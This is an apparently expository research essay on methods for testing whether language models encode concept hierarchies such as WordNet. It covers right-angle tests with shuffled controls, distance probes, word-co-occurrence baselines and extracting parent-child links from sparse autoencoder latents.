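The polytopes are even weaker evidence than the right angles. Any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and in 2,048 dimensions a handful of random vectors will almost always form the corners of a polytope. The theory makes a more specific prediction, that the tokens of each category should gather at its own corner. The size of the shape may also be informative. When another researcher built categories from tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary, the corners lay closer to the centre than the corners for animals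 did. We would expect this because the mean of a hundred perpendicular vectors is a tenth as long as each of them, whereas averaging doesn't shrink anything that real animal tokens have in common.

The critics' other example was weaker. They plotted words for joy and sadness, found them roughly perpendicular, and argued that opposites should point in opposite directions. A coauthor of the paper replied that the plot did not include an estimated vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, the coauthor found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and of 0.68 between sadness and the difference sadness minus joy. The second cosine is far from the zero predicted for a parent and child. The small positive cosine between sadness and joy is also reasonable, since both are emotions and siblings should share their parent's component. But subtracting the sadness vector from an activation may then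 do little to make the output joyful, which matters for using such vectors to control a model.

### What each control rules out

The same author agreed that the early experiments had too few baselines, and the revised paper added several. In one, the authors replaced the true parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from zero. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that any two concepts would pass the test because nearly all directions are perpendicular to each other in 2,048 dimensions.

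However, the nonsense language passes this control too. If we make rube the parent of lant, the inner product is $0 - \tfrac{1}{3}$ and the cosine is −0.5. In general, if $p$ is the parent's vector and $c$ the child's, then

$$p \cdot (c - p) = p \cdot c - \|p\|^2.$$

When a parent $p$ and child $c$ are unrelated, $p \cdot c$ is about zero, so $p \cdot c - \|p\|^2$ is about $-\|p\|^2$. A random parent therefore gives a clearly negative cosine whether or not the true hierarchy is meaningful. Lant passes the test with blegg and fails it with rube only because lant's single token is also one of blegg's tokens.

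To measure the effect of shared tokens, the authors shuffled the unembedding vectors and repeated the test. Each set kept its size and its place in the hierarchy but now held arbitrary words. "Bird" might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "diamond", and "animal" would contain those three and some others. When the authors used all the tokens, the cosine stayed near zero. A cosine near zero is therefore not evidence of a learned hierarchy if the parent's vector was fitted to all of the child's tokens.

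The paper then used a separate 70 per cent sample of tokens for each concept, so that the child's sample was no longer entirely within the parent's. The cosine stayed near zero with the real unembedding vectors but moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones. This difference is the paper's best evidence from the test of right angles.

We can work out what arbitrary categories should score. Suppose that all token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and that each concept vector is the mean of its tokens. Let $s$ be the share of the child's tokens that also went into the parent's vector, and let $r$ be the number of tokens behind the parent's vector divided by the number behind the child's. Then $p \cdot c = s\|p\|^2$ and $\|c\|^2 = r\|p\|^2$, so

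$$\cos(c - p,\; p) = -\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{r + 1 - 2s}}.$$

The table applies this formula to a parent with three times as many tokens as its child.

| Tokens behind the two vectors | $s$ | $r$ | Cosine for arbitrary categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent's include all of the child's | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A separate 70 per cent sample for each | 0.7 | 3 | −0.19 |
| The parent's leave out all of the child's | 0 | 2 | −0.58 |
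| An unrelated concept stands in for the parent | 0 | 3 | −0.50 |

Park and colleagues' estimator is not exactly a mean, but the second row is close to the −0.2 they found for shuffled vectors. Whitening and high dimension thus explain the shuffled result but not the real one. With the real vectors, birds missing from the animal sample must still have scored about as high on the animal direction as the animals in it. The strong form of the objection, that the geometry would look the same in an untrained model, is therefore wrong for this version of the test.

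Nava and Wyart reran the test on Gemma with separate 70 per cent samples. The cosines for true parents were again close to but not exactly zero, while random parents and shuffled vectors gave clearly different values. They also found the same pattern in a model based only on word co-occurrence.

The shuffling still has a weakness, because moving tokens individually breaks up the forms of a word as well as the categories. Park and colleagues included plurals and capitalised forms, and a trained model probably gives "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs" similar vectors. If all four are in the vocabulary, the chance that none of them enters the animal sample is $0.3^4$, or less than 1 per cent, so almost every word missing from the sample would have a near-copy in it. This would push the cosine towards zero even for nonsense categories, provided they included all the forms of each word. Shuffling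 all the forms of a word together would separate the effect of near-copies from the effect of meaning. The rerun by Nava and Wyart probably avoids most of this problem, because their vocabulary keeps only one word for each meaning.

Shuffling is a more useful control than an untrained model, because an untrained model's vectors differ from trained ones in many ways. Trained unembedding vectors vary in length and form clusters, for reasons that may have nothing to do with hierarchies. Shuffling preserves the lengths and clusters and changes only which word has which vector. An untrained matrix is still an easy way to check the code, since it should give roughly the cosines in the table.

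Park and colleagues also ran the test without whitening, and the right angles disappeared. They take this as a sign that the ordinary inner product is the wrong one, but a critic could say that whitening creates the pattern. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports a similar result for an SAE with general and specific latents. The latents had no coherent meaning when the SAE was trained on Gemma-style unembedding vectors without whitening. These results show that whitening matters, but not whether it reveals a structure or imposes one. Shuffling after whitening is more informative, because the real and shuffled vectors have then been through the same transformation.

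Siblings allow a cleaner comparison than parents and children because they usually share no tokens. The theory predicts that the bird and mammal vectors are similar, since both contain the animal vector. Park and colleagues found this similarity across the noun hierarchy. After shuffling, the vectors of parents and children were still similar, but those of siblings were nearly perpendicular.

### What happens when parent and child share no data

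Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, applied the same estimator to mathematics, where definitions determine which concepts include others. For example, every group is a monoid, but not every monoid is a group. A language model wrote a separate set of up to 90 texts for each concept, so a parent and its child had no data in common. Gangloff then computed the concept vectors from other models' activations on those texts.

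Gangloff reports that the predicted right angles did not appear. Right angles don't arise automatically without shared data, since the formula above gives a cosine of −0.71 for arbitrary categories of equal size that share nothing.

The result fits the view that shared tokens produce much of the effect in WordNet, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Gangloff used whole texts and activations from inside the model, and most of the concept names are several tokens long. The models also contained information that the concept vectors missed. A probe trained on statements such as "x is a c" could distinguish true statements from near misses, in which the object belongs to the parent concept but not to the child. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a true statement above a near miss, was about 0.85 in a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 in one with 32 billion. So failing the right-angle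 test doesn't show that a model lacks the hierarchy.

Gangloff's results also show that a random parent is a weak baseline. In one comparison, texts about a concept scored higher on its true parent than on an unrelated concept about 90 per cent of the time. But unrelated concepts tend to be far away in the hierarchy. When Gangloff compared more distant ancestors with unrelated concepts at the same distance, the figure fell to between 49 and 55 per cent, no better than chance. The vectors reflected how close two concepts were, but not which one included the other.

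### How to run the test

The order of the steps matters, because a choice of tokens that suits one test can spoil another.

1. Group all the forms of each word, so that "dog" and "Dogs" always stay together. Hold out 30 per cent of the words, using the same split for the whole hierarchy, and check that the held-out words score near 1 on their own concept and near 0 on unrelated ones. If they don't, the estimated vector does not represent the concept, and its angles mean little.

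2. For the test of right angles, fit the parent's vector only to words that do not belong to the child. The animal vector would then come from fish, mammals and other animals, but not from birds. With a single split for the whole hierarchy and no such exclusion, the child's training words would all be among the parent's, and even nonsense would score zero.

3. Shuffle whole words among the categories, with all their forms, and keep the size and nesting of every set. Repeat the test on many such shuffles. The results should be clearly negative, as in the third row of the table. If they are near zero, some overlap remains.

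4. Replace each true parent with a wrong one of similar size from nearby in the hierarchy. For "heron", fish is a much harder alternative to bird than furniture is. Nava and Wyart used a related control in another test, in which they kept the vectors within each small tree and shuffled only their positions.

5. Repeat the test without whitening, with its own shuffles, and on an untrained model.

Even in a real hierarchy, the cosine for a true parent may not be exactly zero in this version of the test, because an animal vector fitted without birds will lean towards fish and mammals, which makes the cosine somewhat negative. The comparison with the controls therefore matters more than the distance from zero. The result counts as more than an artefact if held-out words score near 1 and the cosines for true parents are much closer to zero than those for shuffled categories and nearby wrong parents.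 If the cosines for true parents are closer to zero than those for shuffled categories but not those for nearby wrong parents, the vectors probably reflect only that the concepts belong to the same topic.

It is also best to report the cosine for each concept and the number of words used to calculate it, because an average over hundreds of concepts can be near zero when positive and negative values cancel. The formula also shows that the score of a meaningless category depends on its size. With separate 70 per cent samples, for instance, the score is −0.24 when the parent has twice as many tokens as the child, but −0.10 when it has ten times as many. A broad concept such as "organism" can therefore score close to zero just because of its size, so its children need to be compared with shuffled sets of exactly the same sizes.

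## Testing whether distances follow the tree, and what word statistics alone would produce

The right-angle test uses one parent and one child at a time, while a distance test uses the whole tree. If a model's vectors follow the organism hierarchy, bird should lie close to fish, further from plant and furthest from flower. Language models' vectors follow WordNet distances to some extent, but so do those of the much simpler word2vec. A distance test therefore needs simple word vectors as a baseline, as well as shuffled labels.

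### Comparing distances directly

The simplest test counts the edges between each pair of concepts in the reference hierarchy, measures the distance between their vectors, and correlates the two lists. The seven organism concepts form 21 pairs, of which six are one edge apart, seven are two apart, four are three apart and four are four apart. The levels need not be evenly spaced in a model's activations, so researchers usually use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the distances.

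The 21 pairs are not independent, because an unusual vector for "fish" changes the distances in all six pairs that include it. To find out what correlation could arise by chance, we can randomly reassign the words to the nodes many times and recompute the correlation each time.

Distances also have no direction. If we made "animal" the root of the tree, "organism" would become its child, but every distance would stay the same. Even a perfect correlation therefore can't show that the model places "organism" above "animal". Kim and colleagues likewise note that, for models that handle images and text, the correlation shows that related labels lie close together, but not whether the vectors encode the order from general to specific.

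Another approach is to cluster the vectors first. The usual algorithm repeatedly joins the two closest groups until only one is left, and the sequence of joins forms a tree. The cophenetic distance between two concepts is the distance between their groups when those groups join. The standard cophenetic correlation compares these distances with the original distances between the vectors, so it measures how well the tree summarises the vectors, but not whether it matches a reference hierarchy such as WordNet. To test that, we have to correlate the cophenetic distances with the distances in the reference hierarchy.

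Clustering also places every concept at the end of a branch, so it can't make "animal" the parent of "bird". Among any three concepts, the two largest cophenetic distances are always equal. In the known tree, animal is one step from both organism and bird, which are two steps apart, so no clustering can reproduce these distances. Clustering only the lowest concepts, here flower, tree, bird and fish, is better, but four concepts are too few for a convincing test. Of the 24 ways to assign them to the four positions, 8 keep the correct pairs together, so a random assignment would match the hierarchy perfectly a third of the time.

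Researchers can also test whether distances resemble those of any tree, without specifying which one. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) does this with Gromov hyperbolicity. Four points can be divided into two pairs in three ways, each giving a sum of the two distances within the pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. For the four lowest organism concepts, for example, the sums are 4, 8 and 8. Gromov hyperbolicity is half the difference between the two largest sums, so it is zero for a tree. The activations were usually more tree-like in the final layers than in the middle ones.

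However, four perpendicular vectors of equal length also score zero, because all their distances are the same. Unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so they can look like a tree. This test therefore needs random vectors as a control. The paper also measured distances between tokens within a prompt, so any tree it detects could reflect grammar or topic rather than a hierarchy of concepts.

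### Training a probe to find the distances

A hierarchy may occupy only a small part of the activation space. Other differences between words could then dominate the raw distances and hide it. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, dealt with this problem for grammar. They trained a matrix $B$ to transform the activations so that squared distances match the number of edges between two words in a sentence's grammatical tree:

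$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx d_{\text{tree}}(i,j)$$

They found such a matrix for ELMo and BERT, two early language models, but not for their baselines.

The distance is squared because a tree then fits exactly. Give each edge its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and let each concept be the sum of the edges that lead to it from the root:

$$\text{bird} = e_{\text{animal}} + e_{\text{bird}}, \qquad \text{fish} = e_{\text{animal}} + e_{\text{fish}}, \qquad \text{flower} = e_{\text{plant}} + e_{\text{flower}}$$

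The squared distance from bird to fish is 2 and from bird to flower is 4, which matches the number of edges between them in the tree. The squared length of each vector is the concept's depth. Park and colleagues predicted this arrangement. Hewitt and Manning's method can also recover depth, using a separate matrix.

The exact construction needs one dimension for every edge, which is impractical for a large tree. In a hyperbolic space, volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with depth. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) found that a hyperbolic probe recovered grammatical trees from BERT better than ordinary probes did. But a probe designed for trees may also fit meaningless trees more easily, so it has to be compared with its own shuffled control.

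In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) applied the distance probe to WordNet. They used 35,352 nouns, holding out about 20 per cent of every category for scoring, and trained a matrix that reduces each activation to 200 dimensions. The correlation in the best layer rose with model size, from 0.12 in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 0.29 in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion. It was about 0.42 in two larger Llama 2 models. The models therefore capture part of WordNet's layout, though a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because an exact fit would need tens of thousands of dimensions.

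The researchers also tested models trained on audio. One trained on English speech scored 0.10. Models trained on music or environmental sounds still scored between 0.04 and 0.08, although their training data contained little speech. This is probably because terms such as "dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet and also sound alike. Text models may benefit in the same way, since both terms contain the word "dog". Running the probe on an untrained text model would measure how much they benefit.

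Orhan and colleagues question whether path length is the right target. Most pairs of nouns are unrelated, and there is little reason to expect a model to represent the distance between "dog" and "river" as precisely as the distance between "dog" and "cat". They trained another probe only to place each concept closer to its direct neighbours in WordNet than to other concepts. This probe was better at ranking neighbours but worse at matching distances. The score depends on the probe's training target, so researchers should choose the target before they see the results.

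### Checking what the probe has learned by itself

A probe is trained on the right answers, so it may learn the hierarchy from them even if the model's activations aren't organised that way. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can learn by themselves. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo's vectors. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict those labels. ELMo can't have learned the random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

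| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large network did nearly as well on meaningless labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4.

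A distance probe predicts numbers, so it needs a different formula. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, shuffled the target values, retrained the probe and repeated this ten times. It then computed the share of the control's error that the real probe removes:

$$\text{probe error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real targets}}{\text{error on the shuffled targets}}$$

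If a probe is wrong by 1.5 edges on average and its control by 2.5, the proportional reduction in error is 0.4. The best control for a hierarchy shuffles the words among the nodes, because the control distances then still form a tree. Shuffling the list of pairwise distances instead would usually produce distances that don't fit any tree, and the control would be too easy to beat.

This control is less informative when the test words are new to the probe. No probe can predict the random position of a word it wasn't trained on, so the control score falls to chance however powerful the probe is. A score above the control's shows that the activations contain information about the tree, but the probe may still place new words by their similarity to siblings in the training set. Orhan and colleagues' split allows this because it doesn't hold out whole branches.

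A high score on random labels may come partly from the model's representations, so it doesn't always mean that the probe is too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this possibility after testing a method that learns a prompt for the language model instead of using a separate classifier. The method reached 74 per cent on random labels, only 20 points below its accuracy on parts of speech.

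Random labels also don't reveal which property a successful probe relies on. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that grammar probes depend on how far apart two words are in the sentence. Orhan and colleagues found this in their control audio models, which scored fairly well on grammar largely because a tree that links each word to its neighbour resembles the correct one. In a WordNet test, the equivalent shortcuts are word frequency, word length and shared tokens. Researchers can check for them by testing how well these properties alone predict the tree distances.

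### How co-occurrence produces a tree

Even a probe that passes these controls may be detecting something simpler than a hierarchy. Nava and Wyart show that word counts are enough to produce much of the expected geometry. They counted how often nouns appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, after removing all other words, and gave closer pairs more weight. If $P_{ij}$ is the resulting probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, their measure of co-occurrence is

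$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

It is zero when two words appear together exactly as often as chance would predict, and it can't exceed 2. On average it falls with distance $d$ in WordNet, roughly as

$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\,d}.$$

The last column of the table converts these values back into frequencies. They are averages over many words, so the organism pairs only illustrate the distances.

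| Edges apart | Example | $f(d)$ | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird and bird | 1.967 | about 120 times |
| 1 | animal and bird | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird and fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | plant and bird | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | flower and bird | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

Training word2vec amounts, approximately, to finding vectors whose inner products reproduce $M$. If co-occurrence depends only on distance in the tree, then so do the inner products, and we can calculate how the vectors should be arranged. For flower, tree, bird and fish, in that order, the inner products are

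$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1.967 & 0.166 & 0.014 & 0.014 \\ 0.166 & 1.967 & 0.014 & 0.014 \\ 0.014 & 0.014 & 1.967 & 0.166 \\ 0.014 & 0.014 & 0.166 & 1.967 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix give the main axes along which the four vectors are spread out, and each eigenvalue measures the strength of an axis. (Nava and Wyart call these axes principal components, though they don't first subtract the mean of the words in the tree.)

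| Flower, tree, bird, fish | What the axis separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| $+,+,+,+$ | nothing; all four share it | $f(0)+f(2)+2f(4) \approx 2.16$ |
| $+,+,-,-$ | plants from animals | $f(0)+f(2)-2f(4) \approx 2.11$ |
| $+,-,0,0$ | flower from tree | $f(0)-f(2) \approx 1.80$ |
| $0,0,+,-$ | bird from fish | $f(0)-f(2) \approx 1.80$ |

Apart from the common axis, the strongest axis separates plants from animals, followed by the two finer axes. The broad eigenvalue exceeds the finer ones by $2(f(2) - f(4))$, which is positive whenever siblings co-occur more than concepts from different branches. The order from coarse to fine therefore doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. Nava and Wyart prove a general version for trees in which every parent has two children and all branches are equally long, assuming only that co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. WordNet's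 branches are irregular, so the proof applies to them only approximately.

The differences are small, however. The distance between two vectors is $\sqrt{2f(0) - 2f(d)}$, which is 1.90 for bird and fish and 1.98 for bird and flower. A clustering algorithm would join the right pairs first, but a little noise could change the result. The pattern is clearer when the same calculation includes the parents. For all seven organism concepts, the eigenvalues are 3.47 for the common axis, 2.71 for plants against animals and 1.80 for each of the finer divisions.

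### Testing the prediction in word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on 15-word subtrees of their contracted WordNet, each with three levels below the root and two children per parent. Only 21 concepts had enough suitable descendants to serve as the root. For each root, they sampled up to 5,000 subtrees, giving every valid subtree the same chance. They compared the inner products predicted by the curve with those of word2vec-style vectors calculated directly from the Wikipedia counts, and with those of Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors.

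They didn't compare the axes one by one, because axes of similar strength are easily mixed. In the four-word example, the eigenvalues 2.16 and 2.11 are so close that noise could replace the common axis and the plant-animal axis with one axis for plants and one for animals. Both pairs of axes span the same plane, so the researchers compared the spaces spanned by the strongest $k$ axes:

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\,\|U_k^{\top} V_k\|_F^2$$

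The columns of $U_k$ are the $k$ strongest axes of the real vectors, and those of $V_k$ are the $k$ strongest predicted axes. The squared norm is the sum of the squared inner products between them. The value of $g(k)$ is 1 if the two spaces are identical and averages $k/15$ if one of them is random. Adding up $g(k) - k/15$ for $k$ from 1 to 15 gives a single score, the alignment area, which is about 0 for random axes and can't exceed 7. Even a good match will fall short of 7, because some axes are equally strong and the choice between them is arbitrary. In the four-word example, the third axis can be any direction in the plane of the two finer divisions, so two nearly identical sets of vectors would score only about 0.83 on average at $k = 3$.

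The researchers used two shuffled baselines. One reassigned vectors to words across the whole vocabulary. The other kept the 15 vectors of each subtree and shuffled only their positions, to rule out that any 15 words on a related topic would match the prediction. Word2vec and Gemma both scored well above the vocabulary-wide shuffle and also above the shuffle within subtrees. With smaller subtrees of seven words, 144 roots qualified, and most still beat the shuffle within subtrees. The result for Gemma also held without whitening, whereas Park and colleagues' right angles did not.

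These results are good evidence that the pattern is widespread, but the 5,000 subtrees from one root share many of their words, so they are far from independent tests. Shuffling positions within a subtree also breaks up the broad and fine divisions at the same time. A stricter control would shuffle plants only among plants and animals only among animals, to test whether the finer levels match as well.

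The match was much weaker in activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and a small Llama model, though still above the baselines. In Orhan and colleagues' experiment, however, the middle layers scored best. The two results are compatible if the tree occupies a part of the activation space that a trained probe can find but that contributes little to the main axes of variation. The experiments used different models and prompts, so running both tests on the same activations would be a better check.

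### A real match without a special mechanism

Nava and Wyart reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles in a co-occurrence model with artificial vectors. They built the vectors from only the WordNet tree and the fitted curve, so that the inner product of any two words' vectors was approximately $f(d)$. The cosines varied more than in Gemma, but the overall pattern was the same.

A language model's vectors can therefore match WordNet just because they reflect which words people use together. For example, people mention birds and fish together more often than birds and flowers, and vectors that reflect this will form a tree. The match disappears when we shuffle the words, so it is real, but it is not evidence that the model has a mechanism specifically for hierarchies.

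That doesn't prove that Gemma's geometry comes from co-occurrence, because language models learn to predict the next token, which is a different task from word2vec's. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) makes the connection more plausible. It shows that, under simplifying assumptions, next-token training also produces vectors whose main axes come from a table of word statistics, in this case which words can follow which contexts. For a small set of sentences about organisms, the strongest axis of that table separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. But the analysis assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary, and Gemma 2B has far fewer.

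Their theory also predicts that models learn the strongest axes first, so broad categories should form before narrow ones. Orhan and colleagues looked for this order during training but found that groups of mammals, such as primates and rodents, did not separate earlier than types of carnivore did. They appear to have tested an audio model, which may have learned many of its categories from how words sound, so the result may not apply to text models.

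Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The claim that function doesn't drive the geometry goes beyond their evidence. They show that word statistics could produce the geometry, but they don't rule out that its usefulness to the model also helps form it. Even if the geometry comes entirely from word statistics, later layers may still use it.

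### Using word vectors as a baseline

Every distance test on a language model should also be run on simple word vectors, with the same words, reference hierarchy and scoring. If both score equally well, the test has found nothing that co-occurrence doesn't explain. If the language model scores higher, a regression can show whether the tree explains anything that the word vectors do not:

$$d_{\text{model}}(i,j) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, d_{\text{word vectors}}(i,j) + \beta_2\, d_{\text{tree}}(i,j) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

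A positive $\beta_2$ means that the model's distances follow the tree more closely than the word vectors alone would predict. To test whether it is larger than expected by chance, we can subtract from the tree distances whatever the word vectors predict, then shuffle the words in what remains. In a similar comparison, Kim and colleagues predicted tree distance from the angles between vectors and found that adding the vectors' lengths did not detectably improve the prediction.

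A difference in training text can make the language model look better than it is. Gemma 2B was trained on three trillion tokens, far more than Wikipedia contains, so it may simply have better estimates of the same word statistics. The Pythia models suit this comparison better because their training text, the Pile, is known, so researchers can calculate word vectors from the same text. They can also calculate the baseline from increasing amounts of text. If the baseline's score is still rising at the largest amount, the remaining gap between it and the model may have nothing to do with hierarchy.

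A more demanding test uses words with several meanings. Word2vec has only one vector for "horse", but in a language model we can check whether the activation for "horse" moves from the animal branch towards the chess pieces when the sentence is about chess. Other words in the sentence, such as "pawn" and "bishop", already suggest chess, so the baseline should be the average word2vec vector of the whole sentence. The model has to place "horse" in the right branch more reliably than that average does.

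There is good evidence that context adds something that fixed word vectors lack. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 300 words in prompts that drew attention to, for example, a word's category or its sensory properties. They then compared the similarities between words across models. These similarities matched more closely between language models than between language models and word2vec or GloVe, another set of fixed word vectors. Scrambling the prompts weakened the match between language models, and both gaps widened in later layers. The study did not compare the shared structure with a reference hierarchy, though, so the closer match may have little to do with WordNet.

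Hu and colleagues also found that changing the prompt moved different words in different directions. The most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation in these movements. The distances between concepts may therefore depend on the prompt, so a test should use several prompts and report how much the score varies across them.

Interventions can help show whether a model uses a hierarchy, which comparing distances cannot do. If we replace the bird component of an activation with a fish component, a model that uses the hierarchy should change its answers about feathers and gills but still treat the concept as an animal. Researchers have to make this replacement before the last layer, because at the last layer they would only be measuring the geometry of the unembedding vectors again.

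## Extracting a hierarchy from unlabelled features

All the tests so far start from concepts a researcher has chosen, such as bird and animal. The alternative is to start from the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which need no labels but come without links between them. Researchers either work out the links afterwards, usually from which latents fire together, or train an SAE with a hierarchy built in. Both approaches face the difficulty that SAE training favours using few latents at a time, which can stop a parent latent from firing on inputs where its child fires.

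### Finding edges from co-activation

Conditional co-activation measures how often a candidate parent $p$ is active when a candidate child $c$ is:

$$P(p \mid c) = \frac{n_{pc}}{n_c}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of inputs that activate the child and $n_{pc}$ is the number that activate both. Suppose the animal latent fires on 1,000 tokens and the bird latent fires on just 300 of those. Then $P(\text{animal} \mid \text{bird})$ is 1 but $P(\text{bird} \mid \text{animal})$ is 0.3, so animal is the more general latent.

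Grandien and colleagues turned this measure into a hierarchy in five steps. They worked with activations from images, but the steps would be the same for text.

1. Run the SAE on 500,000 images and discard any latent that is active on fewer than 20 of them, because its co-activation would be unreliable.
2. Draw an edge from $p$ to $c$ wherever conditional co-activation reaches 0.9.
3. Delete small fragments, keeping a root only if it has at least five descendants.
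4. Delete any latent whose children make up 5 per cent or more of all latents (about 300 in their SAEs). Such latents are often active on almost everything and have no clear meaning.
5. Delete every edge that a longer path already implies, such as one from organism to bird.

The third step can also delete correct structure. It would keep the full organism example, because the root has six descendants, but if the SAE had found only animal, bird and fish, this step would remove all three.

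For the second step they used a weighted version of the measure, from *CFM* (2026), a paper on image models. If $a_c(x)$ is the child's activation strength on input $x$, the formula is

$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x:\ p \text{ and } c \text{ active}} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\ c \text{ active}} a_c(x)}.$$

Weak activations of the child then count for less. Suppose the bird latent fires at strength 5 on 90 tokens about birds and at strength 0.5 on 100 unrelated tokens, and the animal latent fires only on the 90 bird tokens. The unweighted measure gives 0.47, and the weighted one gives 0.9.

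*CFM* sets the threshold at 0.75, the lowest value at which the hierarchies looked free of spurious children. This is a sensible way to explore an SAE, but the plausibility of the resulting edges is weak evidence for the method, because the threshold was chosen to make them look plausible.

A latent that is active on 95 per cent of inputs will appear to be the parent of almost everything, because even an unrelated child has a co-activation of about 0.95 with it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which extracts hierarchies from an SAE with 131,072 latents trained on Gemini activations, therefore adds another condition:

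$$P(p \mid c) \geq 5\,P(p)$$

The parent has to be at least five times as likely to be active when the child is active as it is in general. Since no probability exceeds 1, a latent that is active on more than 20 per cent of tokens can never be a parent, even if it represents a genuine but very broad concept. The procedure also requires a parent to be active on more inputs than its child, which rules out loops. The food and music hierarchies it produced look convincing, but each is a selection of 33 latents from a much larger graph, and Codex, an AI coding tool, wrote the labels. We can't tell from them what share of all the edges is correct.

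Co-activation can also be too low for reasons unrelated to hierarchy. Many SAEs keep only the $k$ highest-scoring latents on each input and set the rest to zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a latent with a positive score can therefore be set to zero because other latents score higher. The animal latent might be zeroed on a sentence with many other concepts, even though the SAE had detected an animal.

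High co-activation also does not show that one concept is a kind of another. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) examined edges of this type and called an edge taxonomic if parent and child shared at least four of their eight top tokens. Only 0.4 per cent of the 916 edges in the core of its graph and 4.8 per cent of 3,409 others qualified. The criterion is strict, since the top eight tokens of a good animal latent could all be mammals and so have no overlap with those of a bird latent. But inspection of one case supported the result. A latent for sentence openings such as "Although" and "Despite" had child latents that mostly tended to fire in the same contexts but did not represent narrower kinds of opening.

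### Checking edges against decoder directions

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes two false parents in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. One was a latent with no clear meaning that fired on 20 per cent of tokens and had perfect co-activation with most of the interpretable latents. It would just pass the fivefold test, because it fired 100 per cent of the time when those latents did, exactly five times its overall rate. The other fired on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but also faintly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political parties appeared to be its child. The fivefold test would probably not remove this edge, because the time latent does not fire especially often.

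Their remedy uses the latents' decoder directions. They train a linear probe to predict when the child latent fires and take the probe's direction, $d_c^*$, as the child's true concept direction. If $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent, the score is

$$S(p, c) = \min(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p).$$

The score is high only if both latents help to reconstruct the child concept. It was low for the political latent and high for two other children of the time latent that were related to it in meaning. Cao and colleagues also require co-activation, because the score alone is not enough. For a latent that fires on "Monday", a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe's direction slightly better than the time latent did.

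A good parent and child may have dissimilar directions, so comparing their directions with each other, though simpler, could miss the relationship. If the child's direction contains only what sets birds apart from other animals, it should be perpendicular to the animal direction. In a standard SAE, Cao and colleagues found an absolute cosine of about 0.06 between latents with perfect co-activation. Random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03.

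At a coarser scale, latents that fire together tend to have similar directions. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) grouped about 16,000 latents from Gemma 2 2B by whether they fired within the same 256 tokens, and then by the cosines between their decoder directions. The two groupings agreed far better than after shuffling. But the groups were as broad as "code and mathematics", and latents that fire within the same 256 tokens may share only a topic. The co-occurrence measure that worked best, the phi coefficient, is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two latents is the parent.

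### How absorption removes an edge

Suppose the activation for a bird token is $a + b$, where $a$ is the animal direction and $b$ is a perpendicular direction specific to birds, both of length 1. Two latents pointing along $a$ and $b$ reconstruct the activation exactly, with an L0 of 2. One latent pointing along $a + b$ reconstructs it equally well, with an L0 of 1. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the single latent. The animal latent still has to fire for other animals, but it is no longer needed for birds. This is called feature absorption, and the table shows its effect on 1,000 animal tokens, 300 of them birds.

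| | Separate animal and bird latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the bird latent | $b$ | $a + b$ |
| Tokens on which the animal latent fires | 1,000 | 700 |
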